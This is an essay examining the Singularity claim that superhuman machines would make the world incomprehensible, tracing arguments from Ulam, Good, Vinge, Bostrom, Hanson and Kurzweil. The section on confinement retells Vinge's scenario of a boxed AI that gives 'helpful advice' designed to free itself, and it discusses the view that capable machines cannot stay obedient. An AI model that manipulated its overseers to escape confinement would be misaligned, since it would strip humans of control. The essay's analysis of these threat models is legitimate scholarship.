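# The Singularity as a World Humans Can No Longer Understand

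## What the claim says, and how understanding differs from control

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in essays of 1983 and 1993, used the word "Singularity" for the point at which machines smarter than humans drive change that humans can no longer follow. The 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes it as a point where "our models must be discarded". In this scenario, people might go on living after that point and would depend on the new world for food, medicine and safety, but they would not understand how it worked or where it was heading.

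The word "singularity" is older than the claim. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Vinge and others have credited the usage to von Neumann, but Ulam was paraphrasing after von Neumann's death and did not record which of them chose the word. He also did not mention thinking machines. Just before that sentence, he described a worry about values, von Neumann's fear that people might one day lose their curiosity about science and fill their minds with quite different things. The remark closest to Vinge's claim comes a few pages later and concerns the growth of human knowledge, without any role for machines. Ulam reports von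 Neumann's regret that no single brain could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of over a third of pure mathematics.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind and make the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people ever needed to make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

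Good attached a condition to his claim about the last invention: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit these words. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* ends its quotation just before them, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Humanity* replaces them with an ellipsis. The omission matters because the condition shows what role Good had in mind for people after the intelligence explosion. They could not work out the machine's design themselves, but they would stay in charge by asking it for instructions and following them. This works only if the machine is already cooperative when they first ask and they can tell good instructions from bad. Good was still not a pessimist. His paper opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

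### Three claims under one word

In 1998 Bostrom separated three claims that people had been combining under the name "singularity". The first is that technical change will become extremely fast. The second is that machines will far exceed the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task, which is what "superintelligence" means. The third is that people cannot predict what lies beyond the singularity. Sandberg later counted nine meanings of the word and found that most fell into roughly these three groups.

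Any of these could hold without the others. Molecular manufacturing might transform industry within a decade while human engineers did all the design. A superintelligence might appear and then change the world slowly, because its experiments took as long as anyone else's. And a world full of superintelligent machines might be fairly easy to predict in outline if the machines kept the goals their builders gave them. Bostrom gave this as one of his reasons for doubting the claim of unpredictability.

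Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that the claims conflict in their strong forms. Forecasters who believe in smooth exponential curves, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, put dates on future technologies. But someone who believes that only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman mind will do has to regard the period after its arrival as unpredictable. A person who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, through the arrival of superhuman AI has therefore accepted the first view and rejected the second. Yudkowsky thought that the modest versions of the claims supported one another well enough, but he was annoyed by the habit of mashing the claims together.

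People still describe the singularity in terms of speed. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity was under way and described it as an exponential curve with no single tipping point. Philosophers often use the word in a similar way. *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines its target by the accelerating growth of some quantity, and *The Future of Humanity* defines it as a very rapid transition, but treats how soon that transition might come as a separate question. Growth figures could confirm all of these statements without showing whether anybody understands what is growing.

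Vinge's Singularity descends from the claim of unpredictability, which contains two ideas. The first, which Sandberg calls a "prediction horizon", is that present knowledge and experience are too limited to show what comes after. A farmer in 1300 could not have predicted the telephone network, but the farmer's child, carried forward to 1950, could have learned to use a telephone and, with enough schooling, to build one. The second and more alarming idea is that even people living at the time, with every chance to study the machines in front of them, could not make sense of what was going on. By 1998 Vinge considered a mild version of this second idea more defensible, in which progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. His intuition still favoured a strong version, in which superhuman minds would be unknowable.

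### What it takes to understand a machine

The mild version leaves open in what respect the world would become less understandable. Someone who understands a system can normally predict what it will do, explain why, check whether its results are right, repair it when it fails, and choose sensibly what to use it for. In everyday life these abilities overlap enough that the word "understanding" covers them all, but a person can have some of them without the others.

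The owner of a microwave oven can predict what it will do, since she knows that soup takes two minutes, and she can check the result with a spoon. She also decides what goes into it and whether to have one at all. But she may not be able to explain why the soup gets hotter than the bowl, and when the oven breaks she calls a technician or buys another. The technician can find and replace the dead part, though he may know little more than she does about how the magnetron, the tube that produces the microwaves, turns electricity into radiation. A physicist can explain the magnetron but might hurt himself trying to repair the oven.

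There is no single answer to whether the owner "understands" her oven, or to whether people would understand a world run by smarter machines. People could lose some of these abilities and keep others, and some losses would be more serious than others.

Explanation is probably what people can most easily do without. Doctors could see that aspirin brought fevers down, and they gave it to patients for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain and fever. Losing the ability to check results would be much worse, because people who cannot tell a good result from a bad one have to take everything on trust. How hard checking is depends heavily on the task. Someone who could never have solved a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute, without knowing how it was solved. Advice on how to run an economy may take decades to show its effects, and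 even then nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

People can keep the power to choose what a machine is for and still be unable to predict what their choice will bring, even though this looks like the safest of the five because it needs no engineering. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave an example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory owner who programs the factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

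### Control without understanding, and the reverse

Control, as distinct from understanding, is the ability to make a system do what one wants, or to stop it, soon enough for that to help. A person can have both control and understanding, only one of them, or neither.

Understanding something is different from controlling it, and a person can have either without the other. A cyclist who builds her own bicycles both understands and controls the one she rides. A lift passenger can control the lift by pressing a button without understanding how it works. A meteorologist can explain what feeds a hurricane and forecast its track days ahead, but she cannot change its course. The people of Florence in 1348 did not understand the plague and could not stop it.

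The lift example shows that one person can control a thing without understanding it when other people do understand it. Engineers who understood lifts decided what the passenger's buttons would do, and inspectors who understand lifts check the cables. If all of them disappeared, the buttons would keep working for a while, and the passenger wouldn't notice the cables fraying. An optimist would like to extend the example to superintelligence, but it supports that case less than it seems to, because in the Singularity no human would understand the thing being controlled.

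People have controlled things that nobody understood. They brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and bred dogs before anyone knew about genes. But they gained that control through slow trial and error, on organisms that were not becoming faster or cleverer than the people in charge of them, and a mistake such as a bad batch of beer did little harm. It is hard to say how much of that control would carry over to a singularity.

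A lack of understanding is not by itself a lack of control, but it may lead to one. Wiener granted that people can perhaps understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried that they might understand it too late. A machine that works much faster than human thought may finish its task long before anyone grasps how it did so. Human criticism of the machine, he wrote, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

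He drew a comparison with a patient who has locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves are sound, but he cannot stand up because he has no sensation of where his limbs are. An operator who has a working off switch but doesn't know what the machine is doing is in much the same condition, because he doesn't know when to press the switch.

Wiener's real examples were only draughts programs, which adjusted their strategy from the record of past games and could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He wrote that such programs had escaped their makers' effective control, but this overstates the case, since any of the makers could have switched the machine off mid-game without losing anything. He could fairly say that designers of such programs no longer understand many of the steps by which the machine reaches its decisions. That loss of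 understanding becomes a loss of control only if people depend on the machine's work too heavily to interrupt it.

### The claim as a chain

The full claim is that machines surpass people, people can no longer understand the machines' work, people come to depend on that work, and so people lose control. Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and any one of them could be false even if the others were true.

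Tests can settle, task by task, whether machines outperform people. But people may still understand work they could not have done themselves, as when a student follows a proof she would never have found. How much of the machines' work people can understand depends on how much they can learn from a stronger machine and how much researchers can learn by examining its internals. This could well differ for predicting, explaining, checking, repairing and choosing.

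Whether people depend on a system is a fact about their economy and habits. Chess programs find moves that no grandmaster would, but people could live without them. If an electricity grid ran on decisions of the same kind, people would depend on it too much to switch it off for a month while they worked out what it was doing.

Everything before the word "so" in this argument could be true and people might still be in charge, as Good hoped, with machines far beyond them telling them how to keep control. Good stated docility only as a condition, and Wiener had given a reason to doubt it a few years earlier. He argued that people want from a machine what slaveholders wanted from a slave, intelligence together with obedience, and that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His example was the clever Greek slave who ends up managing his Roman master, but this is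 an observation about human beings and may not hold for machines that people design.

People could also lose control without passing through the whole chain. Wiener's simplest example is a driver who reacts too slowly and hits a wall, even though he may understand the car perfectly well. A machine no cleverer than its operators, but much faster, could also leave them too little time to react.

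## Vinge's argument from animals, and the 1998 dispute over it

Vinge first published the claim in January 1983, in an opinion column of about 900 words for the popular science magazine *Omni*. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces a passage from it. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His evidence was the trouble science-fiction writers were having with their plots. He thought a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to have a nuclear war happen before then, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

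Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that these writers had felt "an opaque wall across the future". He said they had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon, and even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie beyond the wall. These writers had tried hard to look ahead, but their difficulty proves little. A novelist needs characters whose motives readers can follow, so a future can be useless for fiction and still make sense to people who study it. The difficulty of imagining that future also doesn't show that people living in it would find it baffling.

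In a 2001 interview, which the dictionary also quotes, Vinge recalled that he had first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He reasoned that the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the result would be in some sense unknowable. That does not follow, since people learn to understand many things they did not invent. He needed an argument that superhuman minds would be too far beyond human minds for people to learn to understand what they made, and in the 1993 essay he based one on animals.

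### From natural selection to machines

In the essay, Vinge compared three ways of finding out what happens when a creature tries something new. He wrote that animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection. If thicker fur would help a species, some animals must grow it while others don't, and many winters must pass before the thick-furred ones outnumber the rest. The world acts as its own simulator, so each trial takes about a lifetime and a bad one ends in death.

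People can imagine what an action would do before they try it. A hunter unsure of the river ice can picture it breaking under him and walk around it. Vinge thought that this ability let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines would run such mental trials much faster still, and he concluded that the change would be as radical as the difference between people and the lower animals.

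Vinge also concluded from this that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good had imagined one that would tell people how to manage it. Vinge could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the machines woke up, and he chose the rise of humankind. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

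In the first step of Vinge's argument, humans began to test ideas in their heads, a method that other animals lack or have only to a small degree. In the second, machines use the same method faster. A chess player may lose every game to a very fast computer, but if it searches the same sort of moves and replies that she considers, she isn't yet in the position of a rabbit, because she can play through its lines afterwards and understand what it was doing.

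Five years later, the programmer Hal Finney offered a partial fix to the argument in a mailing-list post (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He pointed out that a machine's simulations could also be larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a human mind can manage, as when the chess computer Deep Blue looked at billions of positions. This is a better reason to expect people to have trouble following the machine, but a bigger simulation is not obviously a different kind of thought.

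### Fast minds, and minds of another kind

Vinge called a sped-up human-equivalent mind "weak superhumanity" and anything beyond that "strong superhumanity." To illustrate the difference, he asked in the 1993 essay whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived through a thousand years, would ever arrive at an idea worthy of a person. He plainly expected that it would not, though he allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

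The example is persuasive, and it works against his own argument from the speed of simulation. If speed does not turn a dog into a person, it will not put a person-like mind as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. A weakly superhuman machine might know and do far more than anyone alive, but it would still think in a human way, and somebody with enough time could follow its thoughts, even if too late to matter. Vinge's claim that the world would pass beyond human understanding therefore depends on strong superhumanity. The comparison of speeds gives no information about that, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the new world would come from thinking about the strong kind.

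Vinge himself guessed that strongly superhuman beings would communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of their egos, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He argued that human ideas of good and evil depend on minds being separate and stable, with only narrow channels between them.

Vinge's meaning is clearer if one asks who should repay a loan after the borrower has merged with two other people and then split into five. But people can understand that question, and lawyers already deal with a simple version of it when companies merge. Vinge described, in ordinary English, beings whose lives would be very strange to people.

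### Why he thought nobody could lock it up

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed using such machines safely by confining them physically or constraining them with rules, and examining their results. The 1993 essay rejects both methods.

To argue against confinement, Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. At that ratio, five years of planning would take less than three minutes of the masters' time. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but the mind would experience three weeks as more than fifty thousand years.

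He did not discuss one defence the masters have, which is to spend a month checking any advice before acting on it. But they would then get much less use out of the machine, and a rival who checked for only a day would overtake them.

Vinge made a similar point about built-in rules, such as the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. He likewise thought that competition would defeat any ban, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

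Neither argument requires the machine to be incomprehensible. The prisoner is a human being, and his masters could understand everything else about him and still not discover his plan in time. Competition can favour a dangerous product whether or not buyers understand how it works. So Vinge's case for a loss of control would still hold if he were wrong that superhuman minds would be unknowable, and it doesn't support that idea.

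He also described the opposite case, in which the rules work and humans command something they cannot understand. A willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. People would live among benevolent gods, in what he called "a new universe we never really understood".

### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly. In 1998, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. The list included Good, Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Hanson himself. Thirteen people sent comments, but Good, Drexler and Minsky did not. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians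 email list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would lengthen their lives and enlarge their minds. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later presented comments by eight of the contributors in an anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*.

Vinge observed that these commentators most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

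Hanson objected to Vinge's claim that people would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand people. He said the comparison ranks all minds on a single line, as if no creature could understand another well above it. Goldfish fail to understand people, he argued, because they seem incapable of understanding anything in the abstract. He added that theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a very wide range of claims, and that humans became general when they acquired language.

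A mind that has crossed this threshold can learn about minds quite unlike its own. Understanding the best new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think that no one could explain those concepts to people. He pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in only a few years. When a subject is too complex for one person, a group can divide it up.

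This is a good answer to the goldfish comparison, and it shifts attention from how superior a mind is to whether anyone can explain it to people. But Hanson was talking about the general nature of a mind, and understanding that may not be enough to understand a particular decision. A person may learn from a textbook how a chess program searches and scores positions and still have no idea why it just moved its rook. A sufficiently detailed explanation might also be too long to read in a lifetime. Vinge later adopted something close to the point about groups. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he described humanity as a whole as already "a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

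Finney was willing to start from an even less flattering comparison, with insects. Insects probably understand nothing, so he considered instead the working model that an insect has of its surroundings. A butterfly's instincts lead it to flowers and away from large animals. Some people would like to catch it, so its instinct to avoid them amounts to a correct prediction about people, in the only terms its model contains. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside human beings without predicting most of what people do. By the same reasoning, people might predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that affect their own lives and miss the rest.

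This is only modest comfort, because instinct prepares a butterfly for something that lunges at it, but not for insecticide or a ploughed meadow. Cockroaches owe their success to large numbers and many generations, in which the individuals with bad models of people died. Humans would presumably want to adapt with fewer deaths. Still, Finney's version removes much of the support that the insect analogy seemed to give the strong claim that people could understand nothing important about a superhuman world, since knowing what to avoid is surely important.

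Bostrom pointed out that if the strong claim is true and nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, then nobody has a reason to bring it about in one way rather than another, because no present action has foreseeable consequences there. He thought a good deal was foreseeable. Independent superintelligences in competition would be economically rational in some respects. More importantly, a superintelligence would have the technology to make the world conform to its values, so a forecaster would mainly have to work out which values its builders were likely to have.

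Bostrom pictured the future as a set of tracks, each ending in the arrangement of matter that best serves some value. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, and that the only implausible part was that anyone would want to build it. Such a machine might be far cleverer than any person, but anyone who knew its purpose could still predict that it would make park benches.

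He acknowledged that even someone who knew a superintelligence would maximise pleasure might be unable to work out what the resulting universe would look like, or have any idea what it would feel like to live there. In that last respect, he granted, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. The weaker part of his argument is the assumption that the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. He allowed that a serious mistake could produce a superintelligence with unintended values. A forecaster who relied on the builders' intentions would then be wrong about the world that resulted.

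Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, objected that a prediction need not be certain to be useful. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was clearly very likely. Forecasters can also rule things out. If nothing can send a signal faster than light, no superintelligence can either, and computer scientists have proved that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve certain problems efficiently. Nielsen conceded that such limits are arguably not the interesting ones, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about the politics and economics of a world with superintelligence, which people would most need to know about if they depended on the machines for food.

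Sandberg worried about how the word "unknowable" affects people who use it. He complained that too many discussions end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, which stops inquiry much as an appeal to the will of God does. He also thought that it made people feel helpless. Hanson agreed, called the word a mental block, and asked Vinge to rebuke those of his fans who scolded others for trying to analyze the post-singularity world.

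An exchange on the same list that July shows the attitude they had in mind. Dan Clemmensen maintained that nobody could assign a probability to any action a superintelligence might choose, unless the laws of physics ruled it out. Hanson (1998), in the thread *The Singularity*, answered that Clemmensen probably could not think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but that other people could. Hanson then offered his own mathematical paper as an example of the kind of forecast he meant. Clemmensen (1998), in the same thread, praised its reasoning but objected that it began from reasonable but unsupported assumptions about the structure and motives of a superintelligence. That criticism is fair, and more useful than the remark that started the exchange, because further work on those assumptions might answer it.

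### Vinge's retreat

Vinge did not issue the rebuke. He said that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the transition came slowly. Hanson's main point was that creatures with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. Vinge replied that he had intuitions against this but no "killer argument", and he acknowledged that several of those intuitions depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems.

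In one of his posts to the list, Vinge illustrated the analogy with a distributed system, which spreads its work over many machines and whose processes can start, stop and regroup as needed. He imagined that some of these processes had the power of a human mind or more, and found it hard to see how the idea of a lasting self could survive there. This may be a good reason to expect superhumans to be strange, but it's a poor reason to think they would be unknowable, since engineers design distributed systems and can describe how they work.

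So he fell back on the mild claim but kept his intuition for the strong one. He had also come to find a tamer picture of superhumans more plausible. Most of what goes on in a human mind happens outside awareness, and Vinge suggested that a superhuman might have a similar mind with a vastly larger unconscious part. That part would coordinate and correlate vast amounts of information, while the self-aware part that made the decisions might be no deeper than a person. Such a creature would be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He borrowed the framework from Minsky, who had described the mind as a society of simpler agents.

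A superhuman of this kind would be easier to talk to, but most of the problem would remain. A woman who recognises her brother across a station may say she knew him by his walk, but she is partly guessing, because she can't observe how her mind recognised him. Vinge's superhuman could be just as friendly and explain just as little about why a bridge should go in one place or why a patient needs a certain drug, so people might understand the superhuman quite well but hardly understand its work.

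Hanson was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". He tried to move the discussion to how soon superhuman machines would appear and how fast things would then change. On 16 September Vinge repeated his two basic points, that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that progress would then become less understandable, and added that they left the form of the new world entirely open. Hanson gave up, writing that he had hoped for a specific concept to analyse, but Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

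This is only partly fair. Vinge's wording commits him to the claim that people would follow these changes less well than earlier ones, which Hanson's summary leaves out. But Vinge did not explain how to measure this or how large the difference had to be. One could argue that progress already became qualitatively less understandable when physicists replaced Newton's mechanics with quantum theory. The strong claim would be disproved if people understood a single important thing about a superhuman world. The mild claim is safer to hold partly because it's hard to think of anything that would disprove it.

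Three days later Vinge returned to the comparison with animals. Another member of the list had proposed that the Singularity is a horizon, which recedes as people become more capable and see further. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way. He still preferred "Singularity" because the human mind had been naturally flexible enough to reach earlier horizons, whereas this change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee or a goldfish and a human. He also compared it to the growth of an embryo into a child. That change seemed to him too great to describe the child as an enhanced embryo, though one could.

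### What an analogy can establish

In July a member of the list had compared people trying to understand posthumans to children trying to understand adults, and had concluded that people could say nothing meaningful about those beyond the Singularity. Hanson (1998), in *Human Speculation on Posthuman Minds & Motives*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, arguing that understanding the adult world is a full-time job for children and that nearly all of them succeed at it. His argument also has a weakness, because children succeed partly by growing adult brains, and people who stay as they are will not grow superhuman ones.

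Nielsen preferred an analogy with bacteria. Both bacteria and humans could be called the dominant species on Earth, and he thought superintelligent machines might likewise settle in a niche that people hardly use. Vinge found this idea especially interesting. He suggested that people might not even recognise such machines as intelligent, and might take them for another force of nature.

Vinge had argued for different analogies in a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies. People fear the era after the Singularity, he wrote, because they reason from how humans treat dumb animals. He thought bacteria and business corporations would be better models. Bacteria exchange genes so freely that the losers often contribute to later solutions, and when a corporation fails, much of its knowledge survives elsewhere. He used these models to consider whether the new world would be cruel. He still called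 that world in a sense beyond human knowing, and for that claim he continued to rely on the comparison with animals.

These comparisons support different conclusions, and it's easy to pick the one that confirms what one already believes. An analogy between two cases holds only if whatever causes the result in the first is also present in the second. Dogs cannot follow the reasons for a trip to the vet. If that is because people think faster, Vinge's conclusion applies to people and machines too, but his own example of a speeded-up dog counts against this explanation. If it is because dogs lack a general language, the conclusion does not carry over, since people have one.

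There might be an ability as far above language as language is above barking. Vinge would then be right, but not for the reason he gave in his argument from faster simulation. None of the participants identified such an ability, and perhaps nobody who lacked it could. Damien Sullivan, who argued that all undamaged humans and other sentient creatures can comprehend the same things, added that he might never know if he was wrong.

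The comparison with animals does show that a gap of this kind is possible. A dog can live with people for years, watch them every day, depend on them for food and medicine, and never learn what money is. Long acquaintance and close observation do not guarantee understanding, which is a reason to doubt that people would simply get used to superhuman machines.

But the gap in understanding between dogs and people doesn't show how likely a similar gap is between people and machines. People have also never been able to explain money to dogs in terms dogs could use, whereas machines that have learned human language could at least try to explain themselves to people. Finding out how far people could follow such explanations would require experiments rather than a comparison with dogs.

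### The signs he said to watch for

Vinge preferred to treat the Singularity as one scenario among several and to look for symptoms that would distinguish them. In the 1993 essay, he expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until the old predictions of true technological unemployment were fulfilled. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. When he began writing, such ideas had seemed to take decades to spread. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

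In 1998 Vinge made the unemployment test stricter, counting unemployment only if it persisted and not if jobs were merely moving to new sectors. He added that the most effective research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists, engineers and other skilled people. Such a shortage is a sign that human minds still limit progress, and it would disappear if machines could do the same work.

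Vinge attached particular importance to how engineers build very large systems. He would bet against the Singularity if they kept designing software deterministically, but thought it was probably coming if they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods to get the performance they wanted. In that case, the most powerful systems might be best described in animal, or at least biological, terms within ten or fifteen years. He thought people would accept some animal unpredictability even where lives were at stake, because the biological approach would probably be more reliable for extremely large systems and people had trusted their lives to animals before.

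This was a good guess. Engineers now produce the most capable AI systems by training them on data and then testing how they behave, which is more like breeding dogs than writing a payroll program. This symptom is also the only one of these that directly concerns understanding, since people who train a system do not specify its workings step by step. Lasting unemployment would show that machines could do people's jobs, and an end to shortages of researchers would show that they could do research, but the people they replaced might still be able to follow what the machines were doing.

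Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would not happen, and he described the signs to expect if it didn't. In the 1993 essay he imagined computer hardware levelling off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to improve it further. The machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

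By 1998 Vinge thought software was the likelier obstacle. He proposed, half in jest, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. If hardware doubled in power every two years, software would gain the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what anyone could do with them. Vinge did not claim that the principle was true, and he admitted that he had given no hint of how to measure the effectiveness of software.

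In this scenario every attempt to build a very large and complex system fails, and analysts in 2050 look back on the year-2000 date bug as the first famous case. On 15 September 1998 Vinge ranked a very sudden Singularity, arising from many small networked processors, as the first possibility. His second was that there would be no Singularity because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. In 2007 he gave a talk titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. People in Murphy's Counterpoint would also face systems too complicated for them to understand, but they would have built those systems themselves, and nobody cleverer would be in charge of them.

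## Growth curves, and Kurzweil's answer that humans will merge with machines

Vinge's half-joking principle implied that faster chips would bring only slow progress in what people could do with them, but Ray Kurzweil expected the chips to transform almost everything. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that technology as a whole improves exponentially and dated the Singularity to 2045. He used the word to mean a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", which would come as people merged with their machines. Vinge expected people to lose track of the new world, but Kurzweil thought they would keep up by changing themselves.

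### The law of accelerating returns

Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve. They improve slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off as they approach some limit. Kurzweil argued that when one technology levels off, engineers have a strong reason to find another, and can use the old one to help develop it. He counted five such technologies in computing since about 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes faster or cheaper, they turned to transistors, and the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept rising. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the pattern as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the one before. Kurzweil called this pattern the law of accelerating returns, and he drew similar curves for computer memory, DNA sequencing and internet traffic.

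Kurzweil got his dates by extending the growth curve for computing. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. He also expected researchers to scan the brain in enough detail to copy its methods, which would let machines pass for human in conversation by 2029. By the mid-2040s, he predicted, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second, equal to ten billion brains. That increase takes about 33 doublings, so he was assuming one every nine months for 25 years. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the 2029 and mid-2040s dates.

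Kurzweil thought that integrated circuits would probably slow down by 2020 and that carbon nanotubes would most likely replace them. Engineers instead stayed with silicon and ran huge numbers of processors in parallel. Sandberg had suggested in 1998 that the industry might do this if the next technology came late. Kurzweil could fairly count parallel processing as another S-curve. But if he can count any improvement that keeps the trend going, only the end of the trend seems able to refute his law.

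### Doubling and infinity

Steady doubling never reaches infinity. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year is 2^t after t years, which is about a thousand after ten years and a million after twenty. Kurzweil believed that the doubling time was getting shorter, but even that doesn't necessarily produce an infinite value at any date.

An exponential curve also has no special point on it. Kurzweil wrote of a "knee" where growth seems to explode, but if a yearly doubling is redrawn with a vertical axis that covers a thousand times the range, the knee moves ten years to the right. Kurzweil arrived at the date of 2045 by choosing an amount of computing that seemed to him large enough to change everything, and reading off the year. With yearly doubling, someone who chose a thousandth of that amount would have put the Singularity in 2035. Kurzweil granted that his Singularity was not literally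 infinite, and said that it would only look that way from a limited perspective.

The result is different if each doubling takes half as long as the last. In the 1998 exchange between Finney and colleagues, Hanson quoted an argument of this kind from Yudkowsky. Suppose that computers as capable as people take over the work of making computers faster. They need two years to double their speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4. If the speed starts at 1, then at the end of each doubling it is

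speed = 4 / (4 − t)

where t is the time in years. This gives 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half, and the speed grows without limit as t approaches 4. In ordinary exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the size already reached. On this curve it is proportional to the square of the size.

No real industry could follow this curve to the end. The thirtieth doubling would take about a tenth of a second, and in that time the machines would have to design new chips, manufacture them and plug them in. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the example to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible scenario. He thought it left out the more important possibility that the machines would become more intelligent as well as faster.

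Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, found that past estimates of world population closely followed such a curve, which reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth started to slow within about a decade of the paper, and on that date there were a little over eight billion people. A forecaster whose curve reaches infinity on a particular date has good reason to think that the pattern will break before then, but the curve does not show how it will break.

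### Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky's series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of design work. Hanson thought this assumption was the mistake. Designers make the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder while the designers get better.

Whether progress speeds up depends on how much more work each doubling of speed takes than the last. Suppose it takes d times as much. The designers also work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes d/2 times as long as the one before. In Yudkowsky's series, d is 1. If d is 1.5, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, about 1.1 years and so on, and infinitely many of them still fit into 8 years. If d is 2, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes 2 years, which is steady exponential growth. If d is 3, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows down even though the designers keep getting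 faster.

Hanson gave several reasons to expect diminishing returns. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average scores on intelligence tests rose steadily during the twentieth century without accelerating. His strongest example was Moore's law, which had not sped up even though computers had made chip engineers far more productive for decades. "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder," he wrote. In the arithmetic above, d seems to have been close to 2.

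This is good evidence against assuming an explosion, but weaker evidence that one can't happen, because throughout that period people still did the part of the work that computers could not. If people were the slowest part of the process, faster computers could not speed it up by much, and taking people out might change the result. Economists have not settled the matter. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new model of whether AI's contribution to AI research could make progress accelerate on its own, in one of the *Notes* published by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

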